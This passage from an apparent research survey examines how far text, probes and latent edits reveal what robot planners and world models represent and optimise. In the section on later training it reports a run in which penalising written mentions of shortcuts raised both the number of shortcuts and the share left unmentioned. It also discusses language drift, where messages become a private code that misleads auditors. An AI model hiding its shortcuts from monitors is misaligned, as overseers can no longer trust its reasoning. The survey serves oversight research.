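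Dividing by *p*₀ is sensible because it gives no credit for sentences that the verbaliser would have written anyway, which partly addresses the attribution problem discussed earlier. But the loss only requires the latents to favour good reasoning over bad. If the bad chain is about the wrong object and both chains mention that the glass is upright, the latents only need to identify the object, and the verbaliser can fill in "upright" from its general knowledge of glasses.

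The order of training raises another doubt. For the first 3,000 steps, the verbaliser learns to reproduce the good chains. For the last 1,500, its weights are fixed and only the student changes. The student can then reduce the loss by producing latents that make the verbaliser favour the good chain, even if other latents would be more useful for planning.

#### What the action module reads

The movement comes from five spatial tokens that the student processes after the six reasoning latents. A small network turns each spatial token's final latent into a point on the robot's planned path in the image. The action module takes as input what the student's earlier layers stored for the spatial tokens. It doesn't read the six reasoning latents directly, and it never reads the verbaliser's text.

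The spatial tokens come after the reasoning latents in the sequence, so the reasoning can influence them, but the size of that influence is unknown. For example, the verbaliser might write that the robot will move slowly because the glass is fragile. Even if the six latents do represent fragility, the spatial tokens may draw only the position of the glass from them, in which case the robot would move the same way for a steel cup.

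Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser sometimes produces plausible but inaccurate descriptions. They add that these errors don't affect the robot, because the verbaliser is used only for interpretation. This also means that an auditor can't detect the errors by measuring how well the robot performs its tasks.

The verbaliser's text can at best show that the reasoning latents contain certain information, and only after the verbaliser has passed the controls for captioners, such as latents taken from another scene. It can't show that the robot acted on that information. To test this, a researcher could copy the six latents from a run with a fragile glass into a run with a steel cup, let the model recompute the spatial tokens, and check whether the movement slows down as the text changes. The five points on the planned path may be a better place to start reading because they come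 from the same tokens as the action module's input, although they show only the planned route and not the reason for it.

The verbaliser loss seems to improve the student. Without it, the average score on three tests of reasoning about robot tasks fell from 52.8 to 48.5. As in TacitVLA, language appears more useful for shaping the latents than for controlling movement. Huang and colleagues freeze the student while they train the action module, so any probe fitted to the student beforehand would remain valid.

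### What language models suggest about later training

Language-model researchers have used the editing test for longer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), someone in an arithmetic problem has five apples and buys three more, and the researchers change the three to a seven midway through the model's reasoning. The model may carry the error forward and answer twelve, notice the mistake and correct it, or answer eight without mentioning the change. The paper links the text's causal effect on the answer to the difficulty of the task.

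Difficulty matters because a model that can't solve a problem internally has to work it out in writing. Trinh and colleagues cite Emmons and colleagues, who argue that a monitor can see the important steps when a task is impossible without written reasoning. By that standard, most robot movements are poorly suited to monitoring through written reasoning. TacitVLA's results on LIBERO show that the network can choose the next movement without reading any text, though it needs written reasoning to count button presses.

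Even when the action depends on the written text, an auditor can only read that text correctly if its words keep their ordinary meaning. When two models exchange messages and the reward depends only on the result, the messages can turn into a private code, which researchers call language drift. In 2019, Lee, Cho and Kiela described this in a pair of models that translated French into English and then that English into German, with a reward for good German. The German improved, but the intermediate English got worse. In 2020, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman distinguished several kinds of drift. Sentences can become ungrammatical, words can change their meaning, or speaker and listener can settle on an interpretation that a person would not share. The last two can mislead an auditor because the text still looks normal.

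A backbone that writes subtasks for an action expert is in much the same position as the French translator. If reinforcement learning rewards only the finished task, "pick up the pillow" could slowly come to mean whichever movement earns the most reward. Continued training on subtasks labelled by people would counteract this, much as the anchoring losses described earlier do for latents.

Rewarding the text directly has a different risk, which is that the model may stop mentioning shortcuts it still takes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also acted on the model's written reasoning. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts fell by 61% in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose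 by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

Pinocchio also puts pressure on written reasoning, but it does so by rewarding agreement between the reasoning and the driving, not by punishing confessions. A planner can raise its score by driving the way it said it would, which is what Foutter and colleagues want. It can also write a justification to fit a path it would have chosen anyway, or one so vague that almost any path fits it, such as "maintain a safe speed". The last written step is a decision from a fixed list, which limits vagueness there, but the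 justification before it is free text.

Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily weaken the link between text and action. According to Manalu and colleagues, Alpamayo-1.5 differs from Alpamayo-R1 only in having had this extra training, and its path was more sensitive to every change of meaning they tried in the text. Negating the written decision moved the path by 0.60 metres, compared with 0.10 for R1. But the car went to the side named in the text in 46% of scenes after the training, compared with 49% before. The text influenced the path more after the training but didn't describe it any better, so a developer would have to measure both after each round of training.

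## Reading world models trained with little or no text

Many world models learn only from video or from playing games, so researchers can use them to test whether language is what makes latents readable. If human concepts are just as easy to find in these models as in models trained on text, then it isn't. Vocabulary lenses don't work on models that never trained on text, so a researcher has to choose a concept, label examples of it and fit a probe. People's concepts therefore still enter the procedure through the labels.

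### Game state in two Atari models

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two models that predict frames of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. DIAMOND is a diffusion model, which produces a frame by gradually removing noise. The true positions of the ball and paddle came from the games' memory.

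In Breakout, linear probes recovered the ball's horizontal position with an *R*² of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND. They did worse on its vertical position, with 0.58 and 0.57. They recovered the paddle's position almost perfectly, but so did a probe on the raw pixels, so that result is poor evidence about either model.

The result for the ball is better evidence, because probes on raw pixels and on an untrained model did worse than always guessing the average position. But scores that low suggest overfitting, so a better probe might find more in the pixels. In IRIS, a probe on the part that turns frames into tokens already scored 0.83 for the ball, and the transformer that predicts the game added only 0.02. The probe therefore mainly shows that IRIS encodes where the ball is in the picture.

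Zhang also tested whether IRIS uses this information, by pushing its latents along a probe's direction:

*h* → *h* + *α* *w*,

where *w* is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. The larger *α* was, the more the model's predictions changed, with a correlation of at least 0.96. Zhang concludes that the model uses what the probe finds. But a bigger push in almost any direction would change the predictions more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The measure also records only how much the predictions changed, which leaves open whether the predicted ball moved to the new position. Zhang reports no such intervention on DIAMOND.

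### States that can be read but not edited

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, applied a stricter test. They trained transformers on the output of two simulators, then edited each model's latents and compared its next prediction with the simulator's output after the same edit. One simulator plays the board game Othello. The other, Rayworld, contains two discs that drift across a flat space, and the model receives only a row of pixels, one for each ray cast from a fixed viewpoint.

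Let *d*(old) be the distance between the model's prediction after the edit and what the simulator would have shown without it, and *d*(new) the distance to what the simulator shows with it. Both count only the pixels or board cells that the edit should change. The score is

Edit Index = (*d*(old) − *d*(new)) / (*d*(old) + *d*(new)).

The score is −1 if the prediction matches the unedited world and +1 if it matches the edited one. A prediction 3 units from the unedited world and 1 unit from the edited one scores 0.5.

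Brodjian and colleagues compared several ways of editing the latent. One makes the smallest change that brings a linear probe's reading to the desired value. Another, the inverse map, uses a small network trained to produce a whole latent from the simulator's state. The probe score below is the share of a trivial baseline's error that the probe eliminates.

| Environment | Linear probe score | Edit Index, edit through the probe | Edit Index, inverse map |
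|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, standard rules | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Othello, standard placement without flipping | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld with 128 rays | 0.872 | −0.10 | +0.59 |

The latents of the model in the second row are perfectly readable, but nobody could edit them. This variant has no flipping, so each token keeps its colour, which is determined by its cell alone. The model therefore does not need to represent colour separately. A probe can infer colour from which cells are full, and it scored 1.000 even on a model with random weights.

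In Rayworld, an edit could make the probe read exactly the new position without making the disc appear there in the predicted frame. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that the model never computes where the discs are in space. It appears instead to shift its recent frames along and gradually refine a picture of the next one, and the inverse map succeeds by writing part of that picture into the latent. Similarly, a probe might recover a cup's position from a household robot's world model that stores only an image of what comes next, but edits made through that probe would fail to change the robot's prediction.

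#### What prediction requires

Brodjian and colleagues explain these results with an idea from computational mechanics, a theory of how much of its past a process must retain. Two histories *x* and *x*′ belong to the same causal state if

*P*(future observations | *x*, *u*) = *P*(future observations | *x*′, *u*)

for every sequence of future inputs *u*, such as the movements of a camera. A model can predict as well as possible without ever distinguishing two such histories. Training on prediction alone therefore gives it no reason to represent any difference between them, and making the model larger doesn't supply one.

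The definition also suggests a remedy, which is to let the inputs *u* vary more. Fewer histories then have identical futures, so the model has to represent more of the underlying state. Brodjian and colleagues tested this by rendering every Rayworld frame from a new viewpoint and giving the model that viewpoint only after it had computed its latent. With eight rays, the Edit Index for edits made through the linear probe rose from +0.21 to +0.55. The gain was smaller with 128 rays.

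This change made the model's state easier to control without adding any text. Captions may work in a similar way, since people can describe or ask about the same scene in many ways and one latent has to support all of these descriptions and questions. If so, text is one of several kinds of training that lead a model to learn a reusable state.

### Motion and physics in video encoders

Researchers have also decoded physical properties from models trained on ordinary video, which are larger than the game simulators. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied two kinds of encoder that learn without text. V-JEPA 2 predicts the latents of hidden parts of a video, and VideoMAE-v2 reconstructs the hidden pixels.

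Their main test used IntPhys, a set of paired videos in which one version is physically impossible, for example because an object vanishes or a cube turns into a cone. Linear probes on V-JEPA 2 performed at chance in the early layers, reached 85–95% accuracy about a third of the way through the network, and became less accurate towards the output. An auditor who read only the final layer would underestimate what the encoder represents.

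Joseph and colleagues also made videos of a rolling ball whose motion they controlled. Probes could read the ball's speed from the first layers onwards, but its direction only from about the depth where plausibility became readable. To count the dimensions that encode direction, they fitted a probe, removed the dimension it used, fitted another to what was left, and repeated this until the probes failed. That took 40 to 50 rounds at the depth where direction first became readable.

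Pushing the latents along one probe's dimension hardly changed the decoded direction of motion, which remained more than 80° from the target. Pushing along all the probes' dimensions together brought it within half a degree. Joseph and colleagues contrast this with language models, where a single internal direction can be enough to control behaviour such as refusal. Text may be responsible for the difference, but the concepts also differ, since refusal is close to yes-or-no and a ball can roll at any angle. They also measured success by decoding the latents again, which doesn't show that the encoder would predict a different video.

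In these encoders, the dimensions for direction and those for plausibility barely overlapped, so a reader that works for one physical concept offers little help in finding another. A conventional physics engine would use the same positions and velocities for direction and plausibility, so someone who had found its velocity variable could use it to check plausibility.

#### Steering measured by the probe that supplied the direction

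In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) tried to change whether a smaller VideoMAE treats a video as possible. A concept activation vector is a probe's weight vector, used as a direction for steering. Alam fitted a probe for "impossible" at layer 5, where it was 70% accurate, and added *α* times its scaled weight vector to the latents. The average probability of "impossible" rose to 1 at *α* = 5 and fell to 0 at *α* = −5.

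But Alam measured the effect with the same probe that supplied the direction. Pushing along a probe's direction necessarily changes that probe's reading, as in Buurmeijer and colleagues' steering of VLAs, so this result would occur even if VideoMAE never used that direction.

Alam also reports that pushes at layers 6 to 11 had no effect on the reading at layer 5, and takes this as evidence that the model represents physics in the earlier layers. Those pushes could not have changed the reading, because the network computes layer 5 before layer 6. Pushes at layers 0 to 4 did change it, so some of the change carries forward. A convincing test would steer V-JEPA 2 and check whether its prediction for a hidden part of the video changes to match.

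### Video generators that receive text

Text-to-video models offer a comparison, since text is an input to their training. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, probed three of them, WAN-1.3B, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B. All three are diffusion models, which normally start from noise and not from a finished video, so Esmati and colleagues ran the process backwards. At each step they computed

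*Z*ₖ = *Z*ₖ₊₁ − Δ*t* · *v*(*Z*ₖ₊₁, *t*ₖ₊₁),

where *Z* is the compressed video, *t* is how far generation has progressed, and *v* is the change that the model predicts. This gave them the model's latents for real videos whose plausibility they knew.

Across IntPhys and a second benchmark, InfLevel, linear probes for plausibility averaged 81.27% accuracy on WAN. They averaged 71.36% on V-JEPA 2 ViT-L, which was trained without text. Probes on all three generators were more accurate than probes on any of the four text-free encoders.

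The experiment can't isolate the effect of text, although the result seems to favour it. Every generator had text as an input and no encoder did, but the two groups also differ in architecture, training objective and data. Esmati and colleagues credit denoising and don't use text to explain the result. To test whether text matters, someone would have to train the same generator twice on the same videos, once with captions and once without.

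The averages also put V-JEPA 2 at a disadvantage, because they include every layer. Joseph and colleagues found that its early layers score near chance. If a third of an encoder's layers score 50% and the rest score 85%, the average is 73%, but an auditor who chose a good layer would get 85%. WAN's best layer reached 88.9%. The generator's advantage could therefore be much smaller in practice than ten percentage points.

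The text-free encoders also did well on exact physical quantities. In videos of a ball flying through the air, probes recovered the ball's starting position almost perfectly from all three generators and from V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE. WAN did worst of the generators on starting velocity, with an *R*² of 0.88, while the other two reached at least 0.99.

The reading also depended on how many steps Esmati and colleagues used to reverse the process. With 20 steps instead of 100, the recovered latents still reproduced the video faithfully, but accuracy on WAN fell from 82% to 57%. An auditor who used only 20 steps might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent plausibility.

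### Whether the output already shows it

Esmati and colleagues state in their paper's subtitle that these models "know more than they show". The models' generated videos often violate physics, even though a probe on their latents can detect whether a real video does. Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, looked for the same kind of hidden knowledge in models that turn a sentence into the movements of a human figure. The positions of such a figure's joints are enough to compute its physics exactly.

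At every step, these models estimate the finished movement from their latents and their other inputs, so the estimate cannot contain any information about the outcome that is missing from those. A probe on the latents may therefore do better simply because the information is easier to extract there.

In Ghorbani's first comparison, a linear probe seemed to reveal hidden information in a model called MDM. A fifth of the way through generation, the probe on the best layer predicted the figure's final balance with an *R*² of 0.838, compared with 0.783 for the balance computed directly from the model's own estimate. Ghorbani then trained flexible readers on both the layer and the estimate, and tuned them with equal care. The table gives their *R*² for one version of MDM, with the fall rate measured on prompts that ask for jumps.

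| Property of the final movement | Reader of the estimate | Reader of a layer | Reader of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance, taking momentum into account | 0.889 | 0.863 | 0.889 |
| Balance, ignoring momentum | 0.830 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| How fast a jumping figure falls | 0.351 | 0.427 | 0.428 |

Adding the layer did not improve predictions of balance. When Ghorbani planted a weak artificial signal about balance in the layer, the same method detected it, so a real improvement would probably have shown up. Only the fall rate was clearly easier to predict with the layer, and most of that advantage was gone by 60% of the way through generation.

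These results close the gap between a model's latents and its own output estimate. They don't explain why WAN scored higher than V-JEPA 2, which is a comparison between different models. They also come from a setting where the output contains the whole figure. The SmartVault's predicted footage omits whatever is behind the screen, so even a perfectly tuned reader of that footage might fail to detect whether the diamond is there.

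#### A signal that linear probes miss

Ghorbani also re-examined one piece of evidence about video. WAN processes a compressed latent of each video rather than raw pixels. The latent comes from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress videos and reconstruct them. Esmati and colleagues found that a linear probe on this latent predicted plausibility no better than chance, and concluded that the diffusion model itself constructs the plausibility signal.

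Ghorbani confirmed that linear probes fail there, then tried a simple transformation that divides the picture into a 4 × 4 grid and measures how much each cell changes from one frame to the next, ignoring whether values go up or down. A linear probe on these measurements picked the impossible video in 78% of IntPhys pairs, and in 80% when it also had the original values for each cell.

In a toy example, a ball vanishes and later reappears, so the value of its cell changes by −1 and then by +1. These changes add up to zero, as they would if the ball had never vanished. Adding up their sizes distinguishes the two videos, because the total is 2 when the ball vanishes and reappears and 0 when it stays.

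So the information was already in a latent that came from compressing video. WAN may still have made it much easier to use. Ghorbani's probe was only 62% accurate when tested on single videos rather than pairs, compared with 81% for WAN, although the WAN figure also covers a second benchmark. Nobody has tested whether WAN's text input contributed to the difference.

The disagreement also suggests that training on text could make a model more readable without adding new information about the scene. It could bring a concept into a form that a simple reader can extract, and a simple reader is less likely than a powerful one to compute the answer by itself.

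### Why models might learn the same concepts

One explanation for these successes is the natural abstraction hypothesis, developed mainly by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. It holds that efficient ways to summarise the world depend mostly on the world and only a little on who is doing the summarising. Anyone predicting a ball's path, for example, benefits from tracking its position and velocity, and can ignore nearly everything about its individual atoms. If the hypothesis is right, a model that learns from video will learn to represent many of the same things as people do, so researchers can look for familiar concepts inside it.

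Brodjian and colleagues' results are a reason not to take this too far. Their Rayworld model could predict well without a usable representation of the discs' positions, because nothing in its training required one. A good summary depends on the predictions it is needed for, as well as on the world. The hypothesis also allows for a system that has several overlapping versions of a concept, or concepts that people lack.

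#### Convergence between vision and language

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues make the related claim that different networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. To compare a vision model with a language model, they use a set of captioned pictures. They find each picture's nearest neighbours in the vision model's latents and its caption's nearest neighbours in the language model's latents, then count how many the two lists share. For example, a mug and a cup should be close together in both models.

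Agreement was higher for more capable language models, but it reached only about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this means strong agreement hidden by noise or weak agreement with major differences.

A later test supports a weaker version of the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić show that larger networks can get higher similarity scores simply because of their size. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of latents disappeared, but vision and language models still overlapped significantly in which items were neighbours.

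Shared neighbours would only partly help an auditor. If the vision model places mugs near cups, a few labelled cups may be enough to build a reader that also recognises mugs. But a reader fitted to a language model can't be used directly on a video model, because that would require the two models' overall arrangements of concepts to match.

#### The same images with and without captions

The closest thing to a controlled comparison uses still images. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), Fan, Tong and colleagues trained two sets of vision models on images from the same collection. One set learned from images alone, while the other, made up of CLIP models, learned to match images with their captions. The researchers tested each vision model by connecting it to a language model and asking questions about pictures.

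The image-only models improved more with size than CLIP did, up to 7 billion parameters, and reached about the same level as CLIP on a wide range of questions. Both kinds of model were tested with the same setup, so good guessing by the language model would not explain this result. Evidently, a trained reader can connect a model's latents to words even if the model was not trained on captions.

But many of the images contained writing, so the training data still included language, and training on images rich in text improved answers to questions about charts and documents. The experiment also didn't involve a planner or use simple probes to look for concepts. Captions might still make concepts easier to find with few labels, and a comparison of trained language interfaces would not reveal that.

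### What the LeJEPA theorem guarantees

The theorem of Klindt and colleagues, introduced earlier, is the strongest theoretical case for readability without text. LeJEPA trains a latent model to place related observations, such as neighbouring video frames, close together in latent space, and to make the latents as a whole follow a Gaussian distribution. The Gaussian requirement stops the model from assigning the same latent to everything.

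The theorem assumes that the true state of the world is a list of *n* independent Gaussian variables, *z*. Each changes between observations according to

*z*′ = *ρz* + √(1 − *ρ*²) *η*,

where *η* is fresh Gaussian noise and *ρ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state persists. The model never sees *z*. It sees only images that some unknown and possibly very complicated process produces from *z*. Let *h*(*z*) be the latent it ends up with. Training minimises

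E ‖*h*(*z*′) − *h*(*z*)‖², with *h*(*z*) distributed as *N*(0, *I*).

Klindt and colleagues prove that the minimum is reached only if *h*(*z*) = *Qz*, where *Q* is a rotation or reflection. The best latent therefore contains the true variables, changed only by that rotation or reflection, however complicated the images are.

The proof splits each latent into a part that is linear in the true variables, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. If these parts account for shares *w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃, … of its variance, its correlation between two neighbouring observations is

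*w*₁*ρ* + *w*₂*ρ*² + *w*₃*ρ*³ + …

Since *ρ* is less than 1, every nonlinear part lowers the correlation between neighbouring latents. With *ρ* = 0.9, a linear latent has a correlation of 0.9, while one that is half linear and half quadratic has 0.855. Bringing neighbouring latents together therefore removes the nonlinear parts.

Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds whose variables are independent and change in a similarly regular way, the guarantee holds only for Gaussian variables. Many facts that people care about are not Gaussian. For example, whether the diamond is in the vault has only two possible values. The theorem also assumes that the latent has exactly as many dimensions as the world has variables.

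Their experiment with a simulated arm shows how much these assumptions matter. When the arm's two joint angles varied as the theorem requires, a linear probe recovered them with an *R*² of up to 0.95. They then trained on frames from an arm pursuing goals, which is closer to a planner's usual experience. At the best spacing between frames, the probe recovered the two angles with an *R*² of 0.80 and 0.78, and the true angles explained only half of the variation in the latents. The goal-directed data violated several assumptions at once, so we can't tell how much each one contributed to the decline.

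#### From variables to names

Even where the theorem applies, each latent may still mix several variables, like the cup and knife positions in the earlier example, until someone finds *Q*. In this ideal case, a person could find *Q* and name the variables after training by labelling only a few scenes with the true positions, since *n* sufficiently different scenes are enough to determine *Q* for *n* variables.

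This works only for variables that the person already knows how to measure. The theorem doesn't identify which variables people would want to ask about. A concept such as "tidy" would be some function of the positions of many objects, and an auditor who recovered every position perfectly would still have to work out that function.

#### Current states and predicted states

The theorem also covers only how the model encodes what it observes, and a planner mostly works with states that it predicts. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested the two separately. They call a model faithful if its latents preserve the full state of the world and its predictions satisfy

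*f*(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = *z*ₜ₊₁,

where *z* is now the model's latent, *f* its predictor and *a* the action. In words, predicting the next latent should give the same result as carrying out the action and encoding what happens.

In one demonstration, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a controller a perfect encoding of a simulated cart and pole but added noise to the model's predictions. Probes on the encoding still scored perfectly because the fault was in a different part of the model. The researchers then examined three trained world models, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on three simple control tasks, and none modelled the dynamics faithfully. When the models learned from pixels, they often estimated velocity inaccurately.

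A probe that finds the cup in the current image therefore needs a separate test on predicted latents. If the planner wrongly predicts that the cup will stay on the table when the action would knock it off, an accurate probe would still show the cup on the table.

### Physical quantities and human concepts

All the experiments on world models in this section looked for physical or visual properties, such as the position of a ball, the direction of its motion, or whether an object vanished. A simulator can label these properties exactly, but it can't do the same for the concepts people most want a planner to respect, such as harm or consent. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a world model trained without text represents such concepts.

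There is reason to expect they would be harder to find. Suppose a care robot's video model watches a person being lifted out of bed. Someone who objects may pull away, so a model that predicts the video well will probably represent signs of resistance. But a frightened person might keep still. If that looks the same as willing cooperation, both before and afterwards, the two histories belong to the same causal state, and training on video doesn't reward the model for separating them.

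Training on captions also pushes a model to distinguish help from force. "The nurse helps him up" and "the nurse forces him up" can describe very similar pictures, and training penalises the model for choosing the wrong sentence. Text might therefore matter little for reading positions and speeds but a great deal for reading consent. This would fit the results so far, but no experiment has tested it. As is usual with text training, however, the model may learn only which pictures people tend to describe as force.

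A video model probably represents some kinds of harm better than others. It has to predict the physical consequences of a fall or a broken bone, so it may well represent those harms. Financial loss or humiliation may barely show in the footage.

*One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) presents WorldModelLens, software that runs the same probing and patching code on different types of world model. It can also learn a linear map from a world model's latents to CLIP's features. A user could then type "a person being hurt" and look for latents that match.

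This gives a text-free model a vocabulary, but one that comes from CLIP. The map learns to predict how CLIP would represent the picture, and CLIP learned from captions people wrote about what they could see. A match would show that the latents contain enough visual detail to predict CLIP's response, but the world model itself might not distinguish hurting someone from any other sudden contact. Such searches could help auditors find candidates for testing, but they have the same weakness as a human simulator.

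Researchers could test the effect of text directly by training two otherwise identical world models on the same videos, one with captions and one without. They could film actors who agree or object to being helped, keeping the movements similar. They would then fit a probe for consent on medical scenes and test it on different situations, such as haircuts, with an untrained model as a control. If the probe transferred equally well in both trained models, captions would be unnecessary for reading this concept. If it transferred only in the model with captions, that would be much stronger evidence for keeping text in a planner's training than experiments on balls and joint angles can provide.

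## Checking what the planner optimises

A planner can accept instructions in English and still choose between plans by comparing vectors that training on text never shaped. To find out what such a system optimises, an auditor has to examine the step that scores each candidate plan, because readable text elsewhere may have little influence on that step.

### Actions in words, goals in pictures

*LaLa-World* uses language prominently everywhere except in the score the planner optimises. It turns numerical actions into sentences such as "move 2 left and 4 up", so that one predictor can learn from captioned video and from robots and simulators with different controls. The predictor is Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small pretrained language model, but the states it predicts are latents from DINOv2 or DINOv3, frozen vision encoders trained on images without text.

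The user specifies the goal with a picture. The encoder *E* turns this picture, *x*(goal), into a latent, and the planner scores a sequence of *H* actions by the squared distance

*C* = ‖ *ê*(*t* + *H*) − *E*(*x*(goal)) ‖²,

where *ê*(*t* + *H*) is the latent that the model predicts for the end of the sequence.

The planner searches for action sequences with a low cost using the cross-entropy method (CEM). It samples random sequences, keeps the few with the lowest cost, samples new ones similar to those, and repeats. On Wall, a simulated task in which an agent must go through a door into another room, it keeps the best ten of 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds, which makes 9,000 imagined futures for a six-step plan.

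LaLa-World averaged a 72.1% success rate across five simulated tasks, compared with 64.6% for the best earlier latent world model, which needed separate training for each domain. In simulated kitchens not in its training data, LaLa-World succeeded in 40.6% of reaching tasks and 46.9% of placing tasks.

An overseer can read the planned actions and look at the goal picture, but can't tell from them how much each difference from the picture counts. Suppose the picture shows a cup on a shelf and no robot in view. Plan A puts the cup on the shelf but leaves the arm in front of the camera. Plan B leaves the cup on the table and withdraws the arm. If the arm shifts the latent by 3 units and the misplaced cup shifts it by 2, the squared distance from the goal is 9 for plan A and 4 for plan B, so the planner chooses B. The arm counts for more than the cup because of how the encoder represents pictures,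 not because anyone decided it should.

Probes could partly reveal these weights. If *w* is a probe's direction for the cup's position, scaled to length 1, the part of the cost that lies along it is

(*w* · (*ê*(*t* + *H*) − *E*(*x*(goal))))².

Comparing this with *C* would show how much of the score concerns the cup, provided that the encoder represents the cup's position linearly.

The words in the plan also need checking, because the predictor may not use them as a person would. The developers reversed the direction words in an action's description while keeping its true outcome fixed, which should make the prediction worse. It did with Qwen3.5, but it hardly changed the accuracy with another language model, Nemotron-1B, whose ordinary prediction error was nearly as low as Qwen3.5's. An overseer who finds "move left" in the log of a planner like the Nemotron one can't assume that it predicted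 a movement to the left.

Scoring plans in latents shaped by text might make the objective more readable, but the developers got lower planning scores with the text-trained encoder they tried. SigLIP2, which was trained on images with text, averaged 37.3, compared with 47.7 for DINOv2, 53.7 for DINOv3 and 63.0 for the two DINO encoders together. These encoders differ in more than their use of text, so the comparison doesn't show that text caused the difference. Still, a developer who cares only about performance would choose the DINO latents.

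#### A language model in place of the search

An appendix to *LaLa-World* describes communicable world modelling, in which a large language model replaces CEM. The language model receives the starting and goal pictures and writes several action sequences. LaLa-World predicts the outcome of each sequence and returns only its cost. The language model then revises its proposals, and after a few rounds the robot carries out the sequence with the lowest cost.

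| Planner | Wall | PointMaze | RoboCasa reaching | DROID score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 95.8% | 56.2% | 40.6% | 40.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 31.2% | 53.1% | 36.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.3% | 26.1% | 17.4% | 44.7 |

The language models used 8 to 96 imagined futures per task, while CEM used 4,500 to 54,000. Both trailed CEM by the most percentage points in PointMaze, where actions are forces on a rolling ball.

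This conversation is less transparent than it looks. An overseer can read every proposal and every cost, but the language model never sees the imagined states. If it writes that a sequence "brings the cup closer to the shelf", it is guessing what the lower cost means, and its explanation could be sincere but wrong. The squared distance between latents still determines which plan the robot carries out.

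### Where other planners use language

The most readable design is an older one called RAP, from *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023), in which the states are text too. One language model proposes each step, writes the state that would follow and helps to score it, while a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search decides which branches to explore further. According to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), the reward for a step is

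*r* = *r*₁^*α* · *r*₂^(1 − *α*),

which combines how likely the model finds the action with how far the action advances the task. With *α* at 0.5, scores of 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.6. In a puzzle about stacking blocks, an overseer can read in each predicted state where every block is supposed to be. The drawback is that one model fills all three roles, so a single misconception can distort the proposal, the predicted outcome and the score together.

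*Tiresias* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses language to propose plans and learned scores to choose among them. One network writes 128 candidate paths from the instruction alone. A second network ranks the paths and keeps eight, a video model generates a video of each, and a third network ranks the videos. The final choice combines both rankings. An overseer can watch the eight videos but sees only numbers for the rankings.

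A VLM that judged the videos could at least explain its verdicts in words. Wu and colleagues tested one, Qwen3.6, on sets of eight randomly sampled paths. No robot carried out the plans, so a path counted as successful if it ended close to a recorded one. Qwen3.6 chose a successful path in 26% of cases, compared with 28% for the network that ranks videos and 39% for that network's ranking combined with the other ranking. Using the VLM instead of the video ranking alone would therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, but nobody tested the VLM in combination with the other ranking.

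*ThinkJEPA* uses a VLM to guide a latent predictor. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkJEPA*, take internal latents from many layers of a VLM that has watched the video, and use them to rescale and shift the predictor's latents *z* at each layer:

*z* → *γ* · *z* + *β*,

where *γ* and *β* depend on the VLM's latents. Forecasts of hand movements improved, with the average error falling from 0.071 to 0.061. When the guidance came only from the VLM's last layer, the one closest to words, the error rose to 0.128. The predictor never receives the VLM's written output, so that text is a poor guide to what influenced the forecast. Readers built for the VLM would work on the guidance, but the forecasts themselves are still V-JEPA latents. ThinkJEPA only makes forecasts so far, and anyone who added a planner would have to decide how to score them.

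*Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) uses a VLM to plan and send text commands to a VLA, which moves the robot. The commands can have nearly any level of detail, from "put the carrot in the pot" to "move left" or a list of points in the image. The VLM processes the scene and the results of earlier commands, writes out its reasoning and issues a new command every 20 steps. Unlike most embodied chains of thought, these commands are certain to matter, because the VLA receives nothing else from the planner.

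But the VLA doesn't always follow the command literally. Chen and colleagues report that "move left" can make the arm move left towards an object rather than just left. When told to reach for a hammer, the robot moved towards a toy vegetable. The VLM detected the error and changed the command to "move right and up to the hammer handle". This correction is useful, but it also shows that the VLM chooses words for their effect on the VLA. Chen and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning to train the VLM to give commands that work, which could cause the language drift described earlier.

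Language can also describe how the world behaves instead of what the robot should do. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (Nguyen and Lee, 2025) gives a world model a manual for a grid-world game, with sentences such as "the ferry chasing you is an enemy". An attention step matches each sentence to an object on the grid, so an overseer could check whether the model has matched the right sentence to the ferry. The system learns a policy from this world model and doesn't search when it plays.

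| System | What decides between plans | What an overseer can read | What remains unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaLa-World | Distance between latents | Actions, goal picture | How the distance weighs differences |
| LaLa-World with a language model | The same distance | Proposals, costs, stated reasons | Why a cost is low |
| RAP | Scores from a language model | Actions and predicted states | What produced the scores |
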